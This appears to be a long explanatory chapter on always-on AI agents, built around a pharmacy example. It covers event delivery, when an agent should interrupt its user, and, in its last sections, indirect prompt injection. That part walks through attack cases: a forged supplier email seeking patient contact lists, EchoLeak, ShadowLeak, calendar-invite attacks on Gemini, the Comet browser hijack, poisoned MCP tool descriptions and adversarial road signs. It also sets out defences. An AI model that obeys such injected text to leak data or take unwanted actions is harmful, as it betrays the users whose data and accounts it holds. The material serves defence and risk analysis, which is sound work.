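Some systems restrict who can connect instead of using signatures. Intel's *MCP Webhook Event API Reference* describes a server that receives events from video-analysis software without authentication but accepts connections only from the same computer. A camera facing the pharmacy's refrigerator could use this arrangement, although any other program on that computer could also send a false event.

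Expiry ends subscriptions that nobody needs any more. Without expiry, if the pharmacy deleted its agent but didn't cancel the subscription, the mail server would keep sending notices to the old address, which might one day belong to someone else. Renewal also restores subscriptions the server has lost. In the April sketch, the server can keep webhook subscriptions only in memory, so a restart deletes them all. pja-ant has clients restore them at the next renewal and send their last saved cursor. If the host renews every hour and the server restarts just after a renewal, events may stop for almost an hour and then arrive together.

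A valid signature shows that the event came from someone with the secret, normally the mail service, and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the email is safe to act on, because the mail service signs events for fraudulent messages too. e2a also passes on the results of SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three checks on whether an email came from the domain it claims. These can expose a forged supplier address, but emails from an attacker who has broken into the supplier's real account would normally pass all three.

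### Duplicates

Webhook services generally promise *at-least-once* delivery, which means they may send an event more than once. If the host stores an event but its confirmation never reaches the service, the service sends the event again. AgentMail, an email service for agents, gives an event the same `event_id` on every retry and on every webhook that receives it. The host can keep a list of these identifiers and ignore any event whose identifier is already on it.

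The host should check the signature, store the event and its identifier together, confirm receipt and only then start the agent. If it waited for the agent to finish before confirming receipt, a run of several minutes could exceed the service's time limit and cause a retry. Two copies of an event can also arrive at almost the same moment. If the host looks up the identifier in one step and saves it in another, it may accept both copies, so the database should refuse to store the same identifier twice.

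Once the host has confirmed an event, the service stops retrying, so the host has to restart the agent's run itself if the run crashes. The restarted agent might then send an email that the first run had already sent. To prevent this, the host can build the email's idempotency key from the event identifier and the recipient. Both attempts then get the same key, even if they are an hour apart or the model has changed the wording, and a mail service that supports such keys will send only the first. But the agent then can't send the same person two different emails about one event unless the host adds something to the key to distinguish them.

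Identifiers don't catch every repetition. If the supplier's clerk presses Send twice, the mailbox receives two messages and the server creates two events with different identifiers. The agent has to read the thread to notice that it has already dealt with the matter.

*Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* (Panke, 2026) points out that services differ widely in how they handle retries, confirmations, identifiers and replay. It proposes a common minimum, but it is one person's draft and services do not have to follow it. A developer who connects the pharmacy to several services therefore has to check each one's rules.

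### Late and out-of-order events

An event can enter a service's log after newer ones, so a host that has already moved its cursor past that point may never see it. *Event polling*, from the email delivery service Mailgun, recommends requesting events from a past time onwards, such as half an hour ago, and checking the newest event on each page of results. If that event is older than a threshold, such as half an hour, the client can rely on the page. Otherwise the client discards the page, waits at least 15 seconds and repeats the request.

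This makes the host less likely to miss events, but it delays every event by about half an hour. That would be acceptable for a weekly delivery report but not for an alert about a failed refrigerator. The host could instead act on urgent events at once and check the same period again later, using identifiers to remove duplicates.

Events can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the supplier promises a delivery on Tuesday and then changes it to Thursday, but the event for the first email needs a retry and arrives second. An agent that trusted the order of arrival would tell the pharmacist to expect the vaccine on Tuesday. The easiest protection is to have the agent treat each event as a signal to check for changes, and read the whole email thread before it acts.

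Sequence numbers help the host detect missing messages. Linq tells clients to save the last chat number they processed before any gap. A client that has received messages 40, 41 and 43 saves 41, so it will request 42 after an interruption. If it saved 43, message 42 could be lost permanently.

### Floods

Suppose the refrigerator's limit is 8 °C and the readings alternate between 7.9 °C and 8.1 °C. If every rise above 8 °C starts a run, the agent could run hundreds of times in an hour. The sensor's software can prevent this by sending one event when the temperature rises above 8 °C and not sending another until it has fallen below 7 °C.

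Email floods are harder to prevent because outsiders control how many messages they send. If 300 messages arrive and the agent takes 40 seconds for each, the last one waits three hours and twenty minutes. Running many agents at once shortens the wait but doesn't lower the bill, so a stranger could run up the pharmacy's costs by sending mail. The host can limit runs per sender or give the agent a single list of the 300 subject lines. Refrigerator alarms need their own queue, or they will wait behind the mail.

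A flood of events can also cause some to be lost on an open connection. OpenCode's stream, for example, fails if the client reads too slowly. A small program that only stores incoming events can keep up much more easily than an agent.

### Loops

An agent can also trigger its own runs. If the pharmacy's host subscribes to every change in the mailbox, a message the agent sends will start another run. The same can happen when the calendar reports an edit the agent made. The host can prevent these loops by recording the identifiers of messages and entries the agent creates and ignoring events about them.

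Loops between two automatic systems are harder to handle. Suppose the pharmacy lets its agent send replies without approval, and the supplier's system acknowledges every email. The agent thanks the supplier for the acknowledgement, the supplier's system acknowledges that email, and so on. At one round a minute from six on Saturday evening until nine on Monday morning, the agent would send 2,340 emails. Removing duplicates wouldn't help, because each email has its own identifier.

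Automatic replies often have a header called `Auto-Submitted`, which exists partly to stop such exchanges. The host has to check it before the connector removes the headers that the model doesn't need. But not every system adds the header, and a reply written by another company's agent may look like ordinary mail. A fixed limit, such as three automatic replies per thread per day, works even when the host can't tell who or what is answering. But the limit could cut off a genuine conversation, so the host should pass the thread to the pharmacist when the agent reaches it.

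### Monitoring in always-on products

OpenClaw wakes on a schedule, every thirty minutes by default, so it runs 48 times a day whether or not anything has happened. If the agent checks the refrigerator only during these runs, a failure just after one check goes unnoticed for almost half an hour. A separate trigger from the sensor would remove that delay.

The large companies' products are harder to compare, since Claude Duet, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse could each use polling, webhooks or both. Dots seems likely to use both, because it can connect to thousands of apps, which differ in which methods they support.

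A customer can test how a product receives events. Suppose the pharmacist sends twenty test messages to the agent's mailbox at random times. If the agent takes anywhere from a few seconds to five minutes to start responding, the product probably polls every five minutes. Consistent delays of a few seconds suggest a webhook or an open connection. To test recovery, the pharmacist can disconnect the mailbox for an hour, send it a message during that time, and see whether the agent responds after it is reconnected.

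## How an agent decides whether an event calls for action

Most events that reach the pharmacy's agent need no response. The supplier might send a newsletter, an invoice and a notice of a late delivery, and only the late delivery justifies interrupting the pharmacist. The *trigger decision* is the judgement of whether an event calls for action, a message to the user, or nothing. The agent can make a false alarm, where it does something nobody wanted, or a miss, where it stays silent when the user needed help.

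### The threshold rule

A standard rule for this decision comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or book an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

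Horvitz distinguishes four outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility u, a number for how good it is for the user. If A means that the program acts, G means that the user wants the help, ¬ means "not" and p is the probability of G, then

value of acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

value of waiting = p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

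The two values are equal at a threshold p*, and the program should act whenever p is higher. The formula for p* is simple if each error's cost is the utility it loses compared with the right choice. A false alarm then costs C_FA = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G), a miss costs C_miss = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), and

p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Suppose that missing the news of a late delivery does the pharmacy 4 units of harm and an unnecessary notice does 1. The threshold for sending a notice is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the agent could instead order the vaccine from another supplier, and an unnecessary order does 20 units of harm, the threshold for ordering is 20 / (20 + 4) = 0.83. An email with a 0.6 probability of reporting a late delivery therefore justifies a notice but not an order.

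For the refrigerator, if we rate the harm of waking the pharmacist for nothing at 10 and the harm of losing the vaccine at 1,000, the rule gives a threshold of about 0.01. The agent should therefore call after ten warm minutes even if 98 of every 100 such calls are unnecessary, because the 2% chance that a call is needed is still above the threshold.

The harm done by each kind of mistake changes during the day. Horvitz notes that an unwanted offer does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and a miss does more when the user is in a hurry. If the pharmacist is explaining a medicine to a patient, the harm of an unnecessary notice might rise from 1 to 4, which would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. The agent can also wait for a better moment. Horvitz measured how long several users looked at a message before they opened the calendar, and found that they took longer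 over longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer when the message was longer.

### Notify, question and review

An agent can also ask before it acts. A question does less harm than a wrong action, but it's slower than doing the right thing immediately. Horvitz therefore uses two thresholds, one between staying silent and asking, and another between asking and acting.

Suppose that answering a question is a loss of 1 for the pharmacist, whether or not the help is wanted. The expected loss is then 4p for silence, 1 for a question, and 20 × (1 − p) for ordering the vaccine immediately. Asking is better than silence when p is above 0.25, and ordering is better than asking only when p is above 0.95. Without the option to ask, the agent would have ordered at 0.83, so being able to ask at a small loss makes it act on its own less often.

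LookOut also did less when it was unsure of the details. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting from the email, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

Chase describes three ways for an always-on agent to involve a person:

- *Notify*: the agent tells the user about an event but takes no action. In Chase's example, it points out a document that needs a signature, which it can't provide.
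- *Question*: the agent asks for information it lacks, such as whether the user wants to attend a conference.
- *Review*: the agent prepares an action, such as an outgoing email, and the user approves, edits or rejects it.

After the supplier's email, the pharmacy's agent could tell the pharmacist the vaccine will arrive on Thursday. It could ask whether to postpone Wednesday's clinic or look for another supplier. Or it could draft messages to the eighteen patients and submit them for review.

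A review prevents an unwanted email from going out, but it takes the pharmacist's time. An agent that drafted a reply to every newsletter would be safe, but reviewing its drafts would be very annoying. Chase's team first sent its agent's requests through Slack, a workplace chat program, where users easily lost track of them. The team then built a separate inbox that lists every open request.

### Rules, language models and small trained models

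The threshold rule needs a probability or a substitute for one. The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as "phone the pharmacist after ten minutes above 8 °C". A fixed rule doesn't calculate a probability, because the developer already weighed the risks when choosing the limit. It takes almost no computing power, gives the same result every time, and is easy to test by warming the probe. But fixed rules are poor at interpreting email. A rule that looks for the word "delay" misses warnings worded differently and might react to a newsletter about avoiding delays.

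A language model can instead read each event and tell a warning from a newsletter. This requires calling the model for every event, including the many that need no response.

With the third kind of trigger, a small trained model scores every event and starts the language model only when the score is high enough. The small model is much cheaper to run than the language model, but it needs training examples and may fail on events unlike them.

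*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on the ProactiveAgent benchmark, a test built from recordings of people using their computers.

### The ProactiveAgent benchmark

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark ProactiveBench, in which an agent suggests a task or stays silent at each event. The researchers' software recorded keyboard and mouse use, web pages and programs, and a language model turned the records into sentences, for example that the user had opened a certain file in a code editor. The test set has 233 recorded events from coding, writing and daily life. For the 6,790 training events, GPT-4o invented the scenarios and the user's activities, using the recordings as a guide.

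Lu and colleagues also trained a judge, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, to predict whether a person would accept a suggestion. Three annotators labelled each of 1,760 examples. The judge was trained on 1,640 of them and was 91.7% accurate on the other 120. GPT-4o was a much worse judge, and never agreed with the annotators when they labelled an agent's offer of help unnecessary.

The main score, F1, combines precision and recall:

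F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of suggestions that the judge accepts, and the benchmark's "false alarm" figure is the share it rejects. Recall normally means the share of needs that the agent meets, but Lu and colleagues also count events where the agent correctly makes no suggestion.

GPT-4o rarely missed a need (98.1% recall), but the judge rejected more than half of its suggestions (48.2% precision), giving it an F1 of 64.6. GPT-4o-mini offered help even when the user had only switched between programs. Training on the artificial events raised the F1 of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, from 60.7 to 66.5, but the judge still rejected half of its suggestions.

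When GPT-4o could offer three suggestions at once, its false-alarm rate fell from 51.9% to 36.4%. This is partly an effect of the scoring, which required only one of the three to be acceptable, although a person would have had to read them all.

### A small model that wakes a large one

Liu and colleagues convert the user's activity into a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each event is a node, and so is each application, file, web address, search query or document that it mentions. Ordinary pattern-matching code finds these items and links each event to its items and to the previous event. If a user edits the same script three times, the code links all three events to one file node. With a text log, a language model would have to connect the three mentions of the file itself. Other nodes group similar items, such as all Python files.

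Each node starts with a list of numbers representing its text and type and, for an event, the time since the previous event. The graph model then updates each node's numbers in three rounds, using the numbers of its neighbours and learned weights that determine how much each neighbour matters. Information can therefore travel across up to three links.

The model then outputs the probability that the current event warrants help and a relevance score for each item linked to that event. If the probability is at least 0.5, the host sends the recent events and up to 20 of the highest-scoring items to a language model, which writes the suggestion.

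In the pharmacy, a graph like this could link the supplier's email to Wednesday's clinic because both mention the flu vaccine, but only if the pattern-matching code could recognise vaccine names.

The graph model takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop, and occupies about 220 MiB of memory. The table compares it with some of the other triggers. The ranking score is the chance that a trigger gives a higher score to an event that requires help than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect trigger 1:

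| Trigger | Ranking score | Time on server | Time on laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the event's verb | 0.585 | Under 0.001 ms | Under 0.001 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, answering yes or no | 0.668 | 40 ms | 162 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, answering yes or no | 0.644 | 79 ms | 1,157 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, writing a suggestion or leaving it blank | 0.505 | 3,927 ms | 11,966 ms |
| Graph model | 0.738 | 11 ms | 14 ms |

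The graph model ranked events best, though it still put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The comparison is less conclusive about rules and language models in general, because the language models in the table are small and the rule only looked up how often events with the same verb had led to a suggestion in the training data. That frequency is a much weaker signal than a refrigerator's temperature.

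Liu and colleagues tested larger models as writers of suggestions. They connected the same graph model to 14 language models, from Qwen3-4B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. F1 rose for all of them, by an average of 16.7 points. The gains ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 to 46.0 for Qwen3-8B. To find out where the gains came from, they removed or replaced parts of the system:

| Version | Mean F1 over 14 models |
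|---|---|
| Full system | 74.0 |
| Language model called at every event | 70.7 |
| Random items in place of the chosen ones | 65.4 |
| Language model decides alone, with similar style instructions | 61.3 |
| Language model decides alone, with the original prompt | 57.3 |

The graph model helped more by choosing items to suggest, which added 8.6 points, than by choosing when to call the language model, which added 3.2. The 8.6 may be too high, because the language model is prompted to build its suggestion around the first listed item, so a random item could do more harm than no item. The version in which the language model decides alone also lacks three worked examples that the full system has, which may explain part of the gap between those two versions.

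The graph model was a lenient filter. It called the language model for 92% of events with recognised items and 59% of those without, or about 81% of all events, though only about 24% of events required a suggestion. Even with the full system, the judge rejected between 32% and 49% of the suggestions, depending on the language model. The study makes a good case that a small model can rank events faster and better than small language models can, but it is much weaker evidence that such a model can prevent unnecessary suggestions.

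The time saved also depends on the number of events. A language model could easily read each of the pharmacy's twenty daily emails, but a program that follows every click on a computer needs a faster method.

### The limits of recorded activity

The people in the benchmark's recordings never received the suggestions, so the test can't show whether a suggestion would have broken their concentration, whether they would have done the task anyway, or whether they would have switched the agent off after a week. The test also counts every rejected suggestion equally, whether the error has a weight of 1 or 20, so the version with the highest F1 isn't necessarily the best one for the pharmacy. With only 233 test events, small differences in F1 are uncertain. The trigger improved F1 for all 14 language models, but they were all tested on the same events, so the results aren't independent.

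Scores also depend on the judge. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the same test events but judged the results by a majority vote of three language models. Qwen3-8B without extra training scored 73.3 there, compared with 26.1 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Differences in the prompts may explain some of the gap, but scores from the two papers can't be compared. *PRISM* reports a 20-point lead over the best earlier system, but takes that system's score from Lu and colleagues, who used a different judge. In a fairer comparison, judged by human experts, *PRISM* scored 84.9, only 2.8 points more than DeepSeek-R1, the large model it had learned from.

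Language models can also differ from people in what they grade as good help. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether a model volunteers useful help during a conversation, and a language model judge grades each reply as pass, partial or fail. The judge gave the same grade as the majority of human raters for 29 of 45 replies. Only three of the disagreements were between pass and fail, and the rest were by one grade.

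### When the probabilities are wrong

The pharmacist may need to know about a late delivery but reject the agent's notice because they have already read the email. Fu and colleagues therefore estimate two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept it. The agent speaks if

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_miss)

With penalties of 1 and 4, the threshold is 0.2 if the need is certain. If the probability of need is 0.25, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 0.5.

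This works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the events given a probability of 0.8 call for help. Fu and colleagues first tried the formula with an ordinary Qwen3-8B, whose estimates were not calibrated. Although the formula is the best rule in theory, it scored an F1 of 70.3, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7. A threshold that used the costs but ignored the probability of need scored only 46.8, because the agent missed most of the needs. After the researchers trained the model to make better estimates and then calibrated them, the formula scored 86.6.

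The graph model's probabilities were also unreliable, differing from the observed frequencies by an average of 34 percentage points. One likely reason is that 88% of its training events were labelled as calling for help, while the judge labelled about 34% of the test events that way. A standard correction, which rescales the probabilities without changing their order, reduced the average gap to 23 points. That gap is still too large for choosing between thresholds such as 0.2 and 0.5.

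The pharmacy can check its agent's probabilities by recording whether the pharmacist found each notice useful. If the agent sends fifty notices with a probability of about 0.8 and the pharmacist finds only twenty useful, the actual rate is 0.4. But this record leaves out events the agent didn't report, so it can't show which of them it should have reported. LookOut addressed this problem by also tracking what users did on their own. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved the message as a relevant example, even if it hadn't offered help. The pharmacy's host could similarly record when the pharmacist replies to an email that the agent ignored.

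More computation can help with borderline cases. *PRISM* makes a quick estimate for every event and reasons longer only when the estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold. The longer reasoning was needed in about 11% of cases and raised F1 from 83.1 to 88.2.

### Many checks, few needs

An agent that checks constantly has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to help. The demonstration program that Lu and colleagues released checks the user's activity every 15 seconds by default, according to Liu and colleagues. That is 240 checks an hour, or 1,920 in an eight-hour day. Suppose that the user really needs help at ten of these checks. The trigger catches 90% of the needs and raises a false alarm at 1% of the other checks, which sounds very accurate:

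| | Number of checks | Agent interrupts | Agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help needed | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| No help needed | 1,910 | About 19 | About 1,891 |

The user gets about 28 interruptions, nine useful and 19 unwanted, so the false-alarm rate by the benchmark's definition is 68%. The 1% is how often the agent interrupts at checks when no interruption is needed. A product could advertise either figure as its false-alarm rate, so a buyer should ask which one is meant.

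Catching all ten needs would add one useful interruption a day, but halving the false alarm rate to 0.5% would remove nine or ten useless ones. To keep useless interruptions to one for every nine useful ones, the trigger would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about 0.05% of the checks when no action is needed.

Whether 19 useless notices are too many depends on how much harm each one does compared with a miss. If a useless notice does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, the day's 19 useless notices and one miss add up to 19 + 4 = 23. An agent that never spoke would miss all 10 events, for a total of 10 × 4 = 40, so the notices are worth having. If each useless notice did more than about 1.9 units of harm, silence would be better. If the agent placed orders without asking, and each mistaken order did 20 units of harm, the total would be 19 × 20 + 4 = 384.

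The calculation treats the checks as independent, which they aren't. The agent usually sees nearly the same screen in two checks 15 seconds apart, so one misunderstanding can cause a series of false alarms. The host should therefore suppress repeats. The repeated checks also give the agent forty chances to notice a need that lasts ten minutes.

The best remedy is often to check less frequently. Suppose the pharmacy's agent makes a trigger decision only when an event arrives, and 10 of the 60 events it receives each day need a response. With the same error rates, it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 50, or once every two days on average.

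### Tests with sensors and phones

Desktop recordings contain little about a person's surroundings. ContextAgent, a 2025 project by many of the researchers who later built the ProAgent glasses, combined several kinds of sensor data and let the model decide whether to help and which tools to use. Yang and colleagues describe its main product as a benchmark of short episodes. They later used CAB-Lite, a dataset from the project, to test existing language and vision models with ten worked examples. The models often offered unnecessary help, missed real needs or called the wrong tools.

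Short episodes can't show how many false alarms a person would get in a day. ProAgent's 92 hours of recordings come closer, but the volunteers only later marked the moments when they had wanted help.

Predicting what a phone user wants can be hard. In FingerTip-20K, a benchmark of smartphone use, a model must predict the user's next intention from a profile, the time, the type of place, recent activities and sometimes screenshots. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 succeeded in 13.8% of cases, even with three screenshots and the user's full history. The best specially trained model reached 26.0%, and a version of their own graph method reached 26.5%. A wrong guess could still lead to a useful suggestion, but it would be a poor reason to act without asking.

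People seem to like some unrequested help. In a second study for *ProactBench*, human raters compared ordinary replies with replies from a model given guidelines for volunteering help. They preferred the guided replies in 80% of 144 comparisons. But these replies were part of ongoing conversations, so the preference may not extend to an agent that interrupts other work.

### Estimating the cost of an interruption

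The penalties of 1, 4 and 20 are invented, and none of these tests measured the real ones. Liu and colleagues cite research on how much attention interruptions demand and how much effort it takes to resume a task, but those studies appeared between 1999 and 2012, before language-model agents existed. Fu and colleagues point out that a miss does more harm as a deadline approaches, and that a false alarm does less harm when the user is visibly stuck. Their system nevertheless assigns each a constant penalty.

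A user can set a threshold without measuring the harm of a miss or a false alarm in money or minutes, because only the ratio between the two matters. The pharmacist could say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If the answer is four, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is 0.2. LookOut let its users adjust how heavily each error counted or set the thresholds directly.

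The answer shouldn't apply to every event. A pharmacist who is tired of notices about invoices might raise the threshold for everything and silence the refrigerator alarm too. Fu and colleagues recommend fixed constraints so that a cost calculation can't suppress critical security warnings. The refrigerator alarm should likewise have a fixed rule that neither the model nor a general notification setting can override.

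## How text from outside can redirect an agent

Indirect prompt injection works because the agent acts on text from outside, which is also why the supplier's email was useful to the pharmacy. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the mail program, and often needs only the victim's email address.

### One sequence for everything

The model receives its whole context, from the standing instructions to the email, as a single sequence of tokens. The host usually marks where each part begins and whether it came from the user or a tool, but these marks are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give them weight, but nothing in the format forces it to treat an email's text only as data. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

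Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, for example, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending their own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never runs whatever the visitor typed. A language model has no separate input for data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that a program can't check the format of an email's text either, because natural language has no fixed format.

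Developers also can't just train the model to ignore every request in an email. If the supplier asks the pharmacy to confirm a quantity by noon, the pharmacist wants the agent to notice and draft a confirmation. A request to forward patient records may be just as polite. Training and filters make the model less likely to confuse the two, but it still makes mistakes.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the problem. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves text, anyone who can write that text can influence somebody else's session. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. An attacker can leave the text on a web page for an application to retrieve, send it by email, or trick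 users into pasting it themselves. The harms they listed include data theft, fraud, false summaries and assistants that stop working.

The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications built by its authors. These were individual examples, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. It also warned about assistants that read email and send data out with no person involved, and about injections that an assistant copies into its memory. Other researchers have since demonstrated both problems in commercial products.

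An attacker can also plant a false fact instead of an order. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes research in which a comment on a coding site appeared to come from the project's maintainer. The user had asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, so the agent prepared to run the attacker's command. In the pharmacy, a forged email about the supplier's new bank account would work similarly. A model that refused every order in an email could still be fooled, because the forged email wouldn't contain an order.

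### From a supplier's email to a leaked patient list

Suppose the pharmacy gets tired of approving drafts and lets the agent send replies itself. An attacker poses as a new wholesaler and sends a price list, with additional text that asks the agent for the names and telephone numbers of everyone booked for Wednesday's clinic. The attack succeeds only if several conditions hold:

| Step | Condition | What would stop the attack |
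|---|---|---|
| The email enters the context | The agent reads mail from strangers | A spam filter or a list of permitted senders |
| The model follows the text | It takes the request for a legitimate part of its work | A model that ignores the request or reports it |
| The agent collects the list | Its calendar tool returns patients' details | Access to appointment times only |
| The list leaves the pharmacy | The agent can send data out without approval | Drafts that a person has to send |

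A schema check wouldn't stop the attack, because every tool call in it could be valid.

If the pharmacy had kept its original rule, the pharmacist would have found a draft containing eighteen patients' names, addressed to a stranger. But holding emails as drafts blocks only one way of leaking the names. If the agent can open any web page, it can still send them out as part of a web address, without leaving anything in the drafts folder.

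The pharmacy can check in its settings whether the agent can read patients' details or send email, but it can only estimate how likely the model is to follow a hostile instruction. The attacker can also send another email with different wording.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent can leak its user's data to a stranger if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. A tool that can read and send email provides all three by itself. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which such leaks had come to light by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave.

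That doesn't protect people who assemble their own agents. With MCP, the pharmacy might install a mail server from one developer and a web browser from another. Each could be reasonable by itself, and neither developer would know that the pharmacy had combined them.

Taking away any one of the three stops the theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this to an imaginary email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked it. In the pharmacy, the first restriction would make the agent miss emails from new customers, the second would remove its access to the calendar that revealed the problem with Wednesday's clinic, and the third would take up more of the pharmacist's time.

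Many other harms don't need all three:

| Harm | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | Tool that changes something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks the patient list | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| It deletes Wednesday's appointments | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| It says that overheated vaccine is safe to use | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

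In the last case, the agent might have read a web page containing false storage advice and an instruction to present that advice as the manufacturer's. The agent needs no access to anything else, and the harm occurs when the pharmacist believes its answer.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and that some other risks are worse. Meta's version therefore extends the third condition to include any change the agent makes, such as deleting a file. Meta notes that an agent following the rule can still misinform users.

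### Email and calendar invitations

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attack much like the one on the pharmacy. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. The attacker sent an employee an email, which stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the instructions in the attacker's email made it put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

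Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft early in 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit, but "real-world" refers to the product it targeted rather than to any known victims.

This kind of attack can be hard to detect afterwards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from ChatGPT's servers, so the victim's company might find no trace of the theft on its computers.

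Calendar invitations can also bring a stranger's text into an agent's context. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions in the titles of invitations sent to accounts that used Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini read the titles, and the instructions led it to use its other tools. In the researchers' own accounts and homes, Gemini opened windows and switched on a boiler. Other versions of the attack deleted appointments, leaked emails or started a video call.

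Nassi and colleagues reported fourteen such attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding software to detect injected text. Google called the techniques theoretical in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of all fourteen. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical before the fixes and expected the fixes to lower the risk to between very low and medium. They adapted their rating scale from car security, so the ratings depend partly on their own judgement.

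### Web pages

A browser agent often works in a browser where the user is already logged in to several sites, so a comment on one site can lead to actions on another. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes such a flaw in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* recounts a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and one of the comments contained instructions for the agent. Following them, Comet fetched a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and posted it in the comments, where the attacker could read it and use it to take over the user's Perplexity account.

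Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* says that they reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and that Perplexity released a first fix two days later and a fuller one the day after that. Beebom still described the flaw as partly unpatched when Brave published it in August. Perplexity maintains that it fixed that flaw, and PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Brave found a second prompt injection route, through screenshots, two months later. Perplexity could have fixed the first flaw and still been vulnerable to the second, because closing one route doesn't change how the model processes text.

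### Tool descriptions

A tool's description enters the context before the agent uses the tool, and it makes sense for the model to follow it because descriptions explain how to use tools correctly. But a dishonest developer can add instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose. The user may never see them because many host applications show only the tool's name or a short summary.

sammorrowdrums (2026), in *mcp-security-workshop*, a catalogue of attacks on MCP, describes an experiment by the security company Invariant Labs with a tool for adding two numbers. Its description told the model to read a private login key from the user's computer and pass it along as an extra argument. The user saw only a correct sum. In another experiment, a hostile server's description changed how the agent used a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent out the user's message history. The hostile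 server's own tool never ran. The pharmacy could therefore leak patients' details through its honest mail connector because it had also installed a dishonest currency converter.

A server can also change a description after the user has approved it. The host can guard against this by storing the approved version and asking for approval again if it changes. It can also display full descriptions and keep untrusted servers in separate sessions. As of March 2026, the catalogue rated protection against deceptive descriptions as only partial, because MCP allowed free text in descriptions and didn't require hosts to show it.

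### Signs and sensors

Written instructions can also reach an agent through a camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed or displayed signs to redirect models that choose a drone's emergency landing site, follow objects from the air or drive a car. They tested most of these attacks in simulation or on recorded images, but also redirected a small robotic vehicle in the real world. The attacker has to know the vehicle's general task and instructions and be able to test signs on the same model beforehand, but needs no access to the vehicle or its software.

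Holding up a sign often isn't enough to redirect an agent. In one example, a driving model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that told it to continue. The researchers' software searched for combinations of wording and appearance that worked across many images. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) argues that optimizing a sign this way is often impractical outside the laboratory, where an attacker can't control the camera's angle. *CHAI* did not target one company's product, so there was no vendor to release a fix. A car can't ignore all signs, because it has to obey a road worker's stop sign.

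In the pharmacy, somebody could stick a note to the refrigerator door, in view of the camera. The thermometer is a much narrower channel because it sends only a temperature, such as 5.2 °C, and not text, but that reading can still be false. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists speech, text in images and fabricated sensor data among the ways to mislead a robot, and cites attacks that use plausible but false warnings to keep a robot stopped.

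### Memory

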